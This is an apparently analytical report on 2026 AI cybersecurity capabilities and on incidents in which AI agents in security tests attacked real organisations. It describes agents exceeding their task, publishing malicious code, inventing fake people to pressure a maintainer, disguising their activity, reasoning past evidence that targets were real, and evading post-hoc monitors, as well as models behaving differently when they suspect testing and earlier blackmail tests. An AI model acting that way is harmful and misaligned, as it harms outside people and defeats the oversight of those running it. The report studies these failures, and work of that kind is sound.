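Anthropic's main evidence on exploits was a test using flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The target was a stripped-down copy of part of Firefox, without the barrier that normally confines a web page's code, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anyone's computer.

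Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) slightly overstated this result, describing it as 181 usable attacks on flaws that Mythos had found. The 181 were successful attempts, perhaps many on the same flaw, and the older model had found the flaws. The gap between 2 and 181 is still very large, and the missing barrier doesn't explain it, since both models attacked the same target.

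### Cheaper models and the same bugs

AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI service for finding and fixing software flaws, ran the test that sceptics cited most. It gave eight cheaper models pieces of code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one in OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully recognised the OpenBSD flaw. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* pointed out that one of the eight cost eleven cents per million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. It concluded that Mythos Preview had found a bug that "commodity models also find".

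But AISLE had already done much of the finding. It selected the relevant code and supplied context, and its question about OpenBSD directed the models to the very operation that was at fault. Mythos Preview started from whole programs, with an instruction that amounted to asking for a vulnerability. (It had some help too. Anthropic's system told each copy of the model to concentrate on one file, but Claude had ranked the files itself.)

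A test that uses only flawed code also can't measure how often a model raises false alarms. Suppose one function in a program of 10,000 has a serious flaw. A model that always flags that function, but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, would get full marks on a test containing only the flawed function. Run on the whole program, it would produce about 500 false reports along with the real one.

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, ran a test closer to what Mythos Preview had done. It gave the files containing the two flaws to several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Most attempts failed even when the researchers named the function to look at.

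AISLE's record of finding flaws in real software is better evidence for the sceptics than its test. AISLE reviewed recent FreeBSD security notices and credited three flaws to itself and three to Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, including one from just before the period it was counting. FreeBSD is only one project and AISLE chose the comparison, but its system found new flaws that nobody had pointed out to it.

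flyingpenguin also noted that a company called Calif had used Opus 4.6 to build a public exploit for the showcased FreeBSD flaw three days after FreeBSD fixed it. This is probably the sceptics' best single fact, because it concerns exploits and a model that anyone could use. It doesn't match what Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview, since a published fix tells everyone where the flaw was. But most organisations take longer than three days to install a fix, so an attacker could do a lot of damage that way.

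The two sides disagreed less about AI's ability to find flaws than it seemed. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, and urged defenders to start using publicly available models at once. A person with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking them and deciding which mattered (The Star, *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, 2026).

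### GPT-5.5 and the benchmarks

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI widely released GPT-5.5, which seemed to be about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On expert-level challenges set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. No catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release, so sceptics reasonably asked why Anthropic's model needed to be withheld.

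Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers two explanations for the similar scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview whose ability was close to GPT-5.5's, while Glasswing's partners got a much stronger version. Several tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models. If two students score 95% on an exam whose answer key is wrong for the other 5%, the exam can't show which student knows more.

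*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two harder tests that appeared in May. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of that component. No other model did this with any of the flaws under the same conditions, though one did it with two when using its developer's own tools. The second, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

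The 157 successes are 17% of the flaws in the test. The researchers who built it estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so the model succeeded on about a quarter of those. Some standard defences were switched off, as in the Firefox test. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and the academics who made ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts from that benchmark.

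Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, the two models may be closer than these estimates, though the direct comparison on ExploitBench makes that less likely.

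Seven months is a substantial lead, but not a new era. If the trend holds, other developers would reach the same level by about November 2026 without any special breakthrough. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the sceptics' argument also gives reason for concern, because if GPT-5.5 is just as capable, dangerous abilities are spreading faster than people thought. If a rival model scores as well, releasing Mythos Preview adds less risk, because attackers could use the rival instead, but that doesn't make software any safer.

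### curl and Firefox

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. When its maintainers received a scan by Mythos Preview, they expected a long list. It contained one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the model found problems to a higher or more advanced degree than earlier tools, and called the affair an amazingly successful marketing stunt.

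Stenberg's experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview can't find serious flaws in every program. It is weaker evidence about how the model compares with earlier ones, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and several AI tools had already scanned it. Even a better tool may find nothing if earlier ones have already caught the flaws. curl also does much less than a browser or an operating system, so there are fewer places where flaws could occur.

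The result at Firefox was very different. By Wiblin's account, Mozilla fixed 25 security flaws in January. Opus 4.6 and a purpose-built set of tools raised that to about 65 a month in February and March. In April Mozilla fixed 423, and Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them.

Mythos Preview doesn't explain the whole jump. The other 152 fixes in April were six times January's total, so Mozilla was clearly also searching harder or fixing faster. Epoch AI notes that more searching may also explain the wider rise in serious vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 average, but Glasswing had provided a large amount of free computing. If these organisations spent four times as much on searching and found 3.6 times as many flaws, they found slightly fewer flaws per dollar than before.

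For this reason, Epoch AI left open how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given budget. It thought the model had improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms and judging severity. Checking is the slowest step, so a model that saves an expert's time can be more useful than one that reports more flaws. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher but noted that it had found no new kinds of flaw.

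### What AISI could test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had less reason to judge the model favorably than Anthropic's partners, who were using it free of charge. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests. In the first, the model had to break into deliberately weakened systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, slightly more than it did in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

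The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% would worry a company whose attacker can try again.

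AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked many ordinary security tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, although Epoch AI notes that the stronger version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

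These findings support the claim that the model can break into weakly defended systems, but not that it can get into a bank. This claim is narrower than the one many people took from the announcement. It is still alarming, because hospitals, schools and small councils often have weak defences.

### Interests, and a correction

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in being known for having the most powerful model. It would also charge Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. But AISLE sells a competing service, and gains if customers believe that cheap models with good tools are enough. Bruce Schneier, who dismissed Mythos as marketing hype and cited AISLE's research as his main evidence, is an adviser to AISLE. Semgrep, whose test undermined AISLE's, also sells code scanning.

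This is a reason to give more weight to AISI, which sells nothing, and to Stenberg, who had no rival scanner to promote, though it doesn't show that anyone was wrong. Their conclusions differ partly because AISI tested whether the model could carry out an attack, while Stenberg learned how many flaws it could find in one very clean program.

Some of the worst exaggeration came from people with no product to sell. A few days after the announcement, Wiblin described Mythos Preview in a video as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic had not claimed that, and Wiblin later wrote that he regretted saying it and explained his mistake. The model could apparently find serious flaws in every major operating system, and he had assumed it could therefore get into most devices, as elite government hackers with that ability can. But iPhones are exceptionally hard to break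 into, and a model can find flaws in a system without being able to combine them into a successful attack. Anthropic had not published enough for anyone to know whether Mythos Preview could do that.

He retracted the claim well, quoting the sentence, saying what was wrong with it, and keeping the part he still believed, that AI had become very important for computer security. He put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50%. Anyone who saw only the April video would still have the wrong idea, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim.

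### After the wider release

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The company now restricted what most people could use such a model for, instead of who could use it. Fable 5 came with classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, only to Glasswing's members.

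Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers ordinary programmers and biologists as well as attackers, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the company prevented.

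If the April warning was right, the months since June should show some sign of it. The clearest change is in the number of known vulnerabilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the public list passed 100,000 new entries for the year on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. It grew by 17,049 in October alone, nearly four times as much as in October 2025. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, reports that the busiest week, in mid-October, added 5,461.

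More published flaws can mean safer software, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. The number of flaws attackers use matters more, and it changed less. The set that most urgently needs fixing, because attackers are using the flaws or probably soon will, had hardly grown. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. That fall is worrying, but it is weak evidence of the wider release's effect, since Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three weeks of that period.

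Criminals had begun to use AI in this way. In May, Google announced that it had caught a major crime group that had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Anthropic had warned officials about this kind of event, though Google detected it before the mass attack happened. It also came before Fable 5, so that release can't have caused it.

In November several large American systems failed within a week, including Microsoft 365, air traffic control and the NSA's classified network. Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, called the failures the start of a "vulnpocalypse", but she accepted that faulty updates had probably caused most of them. By 18 November, no company or agency had called any of the failures an attack.

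She suspected that companies were rushing out fixes for flaws that AI had found, and breaking things in the process. Thompson (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*. In *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, McAfee (2026) relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. The explanation is plausible for some of the failures, such as Microsoft's outage, which the company traced to a bug in a July update. It fits the grounding of flights less well, because the transport secretary blamed a contractor who was replacing copper wiring with fibre.

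If Perlroth is right, the most visible damage so far from AI's hacking ability came from efforts to defend against it. Anthropic had said the transition might be tumultuous, but it was thinking mainly of attackers.

### Was the restriction justified?

Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was a good reason to keep it from the public, but its ability to find flaws was a weak one. Public models could already find more flaws than maintainers could fix, and a wider release might have helped small companies and volunteers who weren't on Anthropic's list. Several tests, some of them checked by outsiders, point to a large advance in building exploits, and in April Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to stop misuse. The nine-week delay while it built them was a minor drawback.

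The absence of a catastrophe after June doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary. Fable 5 had safeguards against helping attackers, so its release is a poor test of what attackers would have done with a model without safeguards. Anthropic also needs better evidence before it can take credit for the absence of a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 was available throughout, attackers may have been slow to change their habits, and some break-ins take months to discover.

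The delay did less for defenders than Anthropic had hoped. In May, Anthropic knew of fixes for 97 of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects, and by 2 November it knew of 629. At that rate, roughly 100 a month, the 4,458 reported flaws that were still unfixed would take almost four years to fix. These figures leave out flaws that Glasswing's members fixed in their own products. The restriction gave the projects more time, but they were short of people, and $4 million isn't enough to hire many.

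Secrecy also slowed the sharing of what Glasswing's members learned. According to Tech Brew, the members themselves had asked for the confidentiality agreements that Anthropic loosened in May. Apart from the few bodies Anthropic invited, outside researchers who doubted the claims could not test the model. Mark Riedl had made the same complaint about GPT-2 seven years earlier.

The harder test will come when somebody releases a model this capable without safeguards, for example as an open model. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Attackers will then be able to search the open-source code that Anthropic has already searched, where thousands of the flaws it reported may still be unfixed.

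In October, Anthropic replaced its invitation list with a three-level access programme that security professionals can apply to join. If it had opened applications in April, a hospital's security team or a sceptical researcher could have asked for the model on the same terms as Microsoft.

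## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. Researchers had also warned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, might harm people without being asked to. Until 2026, most of the evidence for this second risk came from staged scenarios.

The best known are Anthropic's blackmail tests of June 2025. In one, a model that handled a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose him. The study's text, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reports that models from every provider tested would do at least some harm of this kind. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning",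 but that it knew of no such case in real use.

A month later, twelve researchers at AISI criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that nobody intended, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Psychologists told impressive anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language until one of them, Herbert Terrace, studied video of his own chimpanzee and concluded that it was mostly copying its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues warned AI researchers against the same faults: attributing human traits too freely, relying on anecdote and description, and lacking a strong theory.

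The blackmail study is open to these criticisms. "Deliberate strategic reasoning" is a strong phrase for text that a model produced in a story where blackmail was the obvious next scene and Anthropic had closed off most of the harmless options. But a contrived test can find a real fault. Crash tests find real faults in cars, though they don't show how often the cars will crash. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had just been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it described as tests.

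Defenders of such tests had few cases from outside the laboratory. Anthropic later pointed to one alarming but anecdotal case, in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### One disclosure led to the next

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It stopped all such testing that day, had found three break-ins by the next day, and disclosed them publicly on 30 July. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and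 neither had noticed anything.

The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting material for METR to review, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported that this had turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as bad:

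- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database.
- Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
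- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

UK AISI found its own incident separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the tests within an hour. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When a member of the public spotted the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier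 activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

Of the three organisations, only OpenAI reported that models had broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but they used a connection that a configuration mistake had left open. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools.

### How far the incidents answer the critics

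The maintainer was a real person, so critics can no longer say that models do such things only in fiction. Nobody had told the agent to deceive him, and AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

There is now good evidence that agents may harm strangers to finish a job, but these incidents give little support to the most dramatic reading of the blackmail tests, in which a model acts to save itself. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and AISI thinks its agents were trying to complete the challenge.

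The task was also unusual, since every one of these exercises instructed the agent to break into something. Some of AISI's instructions also mistakenly put the intended route to the solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with that fault, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The faulty instructions only partly explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

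Sceptics can fairly add that the testers had switched off the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that members of Project Glasswing use Mythos 5 without those filters.

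It is hard to tell from these searches how common the behaviour is. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In many of Anthropic's runs, the model may never have had both a working connection and a reason to misuse it, so the lower figure is a poor guide to what happens when it has both. The higher figure comes from one difficult challenge, and neither figure estimates how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work.

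The harm was real but limited. Strangers lost credentials and records at the companies that Claude broke into. For its own incident, UK AISI wrote in August that its investigations had "not evidenced" any harm, while acknowledging that some actions had a limited effect in the real world. AISI was more definite by October, when *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated that the incident caused no real-world harm. The overall harm was very small compared with what people fear from rogue AI, but AISI also wrote that in several of its cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success.

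### What the model wrote and what it did

In July Anthropic said that Claude had mistaken the real systems it found for part of the exercise, because its instructions said it had no internet access. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew this account and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

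Summerfield and colleagues had warned against much the same mistake of taking a model's words at face value. They worried, as critics of scheming research usually do, that it would make a model seem more sinister than it is, whereas in this case it made the model seem more innocent.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier work, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

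Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a similar experiment for AISI on the attack against the open-source project. An agent on a long task can't keep its whole history in context, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, added up to 16 details to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

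After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

That last result suggests that a plain prohibition, which AISI had not given its agents, would have prevented most of the trouble. But an agent that ignores a prohibition 12% of the time is not safe to leave unsupervised, and with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, and a model might obey it more reliably from them. The 25 out of 25 result mainly measures persistence, because each run restarted at the moment of attack. XenoSpectrum reports that in Anthropic's analysis,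 recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but the model almost never stopped once it had begun.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. It often cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many real projects do. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". Other researchers can test for it by checking whether a model's errors all favour the same conclusion, though critics might dislike another term normally used for people. The researchers compiled the list from answers they had already read, so the count is worth repeating on new cases.

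These bad reasons can also mislead the software meant to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. Models can make the same mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models used inside the company showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time.

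### Better behaviour, or better at noticing tests?

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate reports on the AISI incident. The two groups had read the same unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. METR is also due to review the incident.

Anthropic judged its model more harshly than it had in September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5's actions had affected real people and organisations. It called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In its own four incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents. At AISI, however, Mythos 5 disguised what it had done, and one agent left public messages offering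 to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

XenoSpectrum reports that the second investigation also found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing at the test computer's password in six of the eight other runs Anthropic examined. This seems to conflict with AISI's first account, published in August, which said that no agent attacked its systems. Both statements can be true if the password protected only the sealed-off test machine.

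Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they noticed they were being tested.

AISI's evidence comes from 100 simulated security challenges that its researchers built after the incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an innocent third party, and how often it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated:

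| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Wrote that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | under 10% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% |

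The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, so Anthropic's improvement is not a general trend. The results may also be distorted when a model notices the test. If it recognises that the other people are simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, and the test will exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high for this reason, although the attacks still broke its instructions. The test can also hide danger, because a model may behave unusually well when it recognises that testers are checking its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being checked in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

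Could suspicion alone explain the improvement? Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test of its conduct. Mythos 5 then attacked in about 61% of the runs in which it had no suspicion (0.60 / 0.98). If Opus 5 were just as dangerous when unsuspecting, it would have to be suspicious in this share of runs to bring its overall rate down to 1%:

1 − 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 98%

In its own audits, Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity as well as its words and found that awareness of being tested shaped its choices in 32% of transcripts. If that rate had applied in AISI's tests, the attack rate would have fallen only to about 42%. This calculation isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's audits used different scenarios and AISI's may be easier to recognise as tests. But it suggests that Opus 5 would have to suspect a test nearly every time to account for the whole drop, and that better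 training probably explains some of it.

The reasons models gave for holding back support the same conclusion. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. Mythos 5 might therefore have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. However, a model might also write that the attack was wrong if it suspected that its conduct was being tested.

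Anthropic's results are a further reason for caution about the newer models. In its September simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3% respectively. The tests differed in their scenarios and in what they counted, but the gap is so large that neither set of figures is a good prediction of behaviour outside the laboratory. Anthropic also noted that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

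Developers have known about this problem for at least a year. In 2025 Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model while reporting that it was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice has reached 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic does not report whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Publishing that effect would help more than publishing another low attack rate. Researchers could measure it, for example, by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test, rerunning the same scenarios and reporting the difference.

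### The price of disclosure

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and it found its fourth because METR was going to look. Meta and Google reported their own incidents in August and September.

Disclosure then brought regulatory scrutiny. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters said Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover tests like these.

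Disclosure may have hurt AISI too. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that Anthropic had also paused some outside security tests. A pause was reasonable while everyone repaired their test environments. But if testers lose early access after admitting mistakes, other testers have a reason to admit less.

An investigation is not a penalty, and it could establish facts that the companies left out. Still, a company that finds an incident nobody else has noticed will now think about fines. If money were all that mattered, it would disclose only when

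F < d × C

where F is the fine it expects after disclosing, C the fine for concealing the incident, and d the chance that the incident comes out anyway. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine is €1.5 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10%, concealment carries an expected fine of at most €150 million, so any larger fine for an incident that the company reported itself would make silence cheaper. Money is not all that matters, because concealment can ruin a reputation and employees talk. But the chance of discovery may well be low when victims don't notice the break-in.

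A company can also avoid this choice by never searching its records. Anthropic voluntarily searched 481 million transcripts. If regulators investigate only the companies that searched and reported what they found, others will learn to search less. It would make more sense to penalise developers that fail to check their records, and to be more lenient with those that check and report promptly.

The case for penalties is that voluntary disclosures flatter the companies that make them. Anthropic chose the timing and wording of its July post, which compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's and blamed its own mainly on the test set-up. A company risks only embarrassment by publishing a flattering blog post, not the fine it could face for misleading a regulator. But Anthropic corrected the post six weeks later, acknowledging publicly that its model was more at fault than it had first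 said. A company that expected its admissions to be used against it would have had good reason not to make that correction.

Outside reviewers can make disclosure more reliable without any threat of a fine if they get enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. METR's agreement on the four incidents is much better because it gives investigators wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with them.

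American aviation regulators have a useful compromise. They generally waive the penalty for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Under a similar rule, AISI's incident would probably count as a near miss because the attacks failed. Anthropic's break-ins look more like accidents because outsiders lost data. Those outsiders should be able to claim compensation no matter how promptly the company reported the break-ins.

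## California's disclosure law and the proposals to go further

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the state. But state officials put the break-in below the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires AI companies to disclose information. The state settled on that approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted companies directly. By December 2026, Newsom, OpenAI and the head of Anthropic had all asked for tougher rules.

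### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. As Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. While the legislature was considering the bill, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Critics also called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They had a point about open models, since a developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

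Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He asked three academic leaders, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to prepare the report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and in July he added the report's recommendations on transparency.

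The members of Congress were right that in 2024 nobody had seen an AI agent escape and attack strangers. Several agents had done so by 2026, so Wiener was right to take the possibility seriously. But SB 1047 was aimed at catastrophes, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to one.

SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The shutdown switch the bill required would not have helped, because OpenAI didn't yet know its model had got out. The required audits might have helped more if an auditor had noticed that the test environment was insecure.

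### Acting before the evidence is in

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices, require them to publish the evidence, and make sure that outsiders can check it. They did not want legislators to wait for a disaster, and they counted simulations, hostile testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed.

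This approach responds to the evidence dilemma, in which acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can allow harm to occur before rules are in place. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of the law with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy.

Some made-up numbers show when this makes sense. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody restrains it, it will do 100 units of damage. Restrictions would prevent that damage but cost 10 units whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20 (0.2 × 100), so restricting at once is better. But the government could instead require disclosure for a year, learn whether the danger is real, and restrict only if it is. If a real danger would do D units of damage during that year, the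 expected cost of waiting is:

0.2 × (D + 10)

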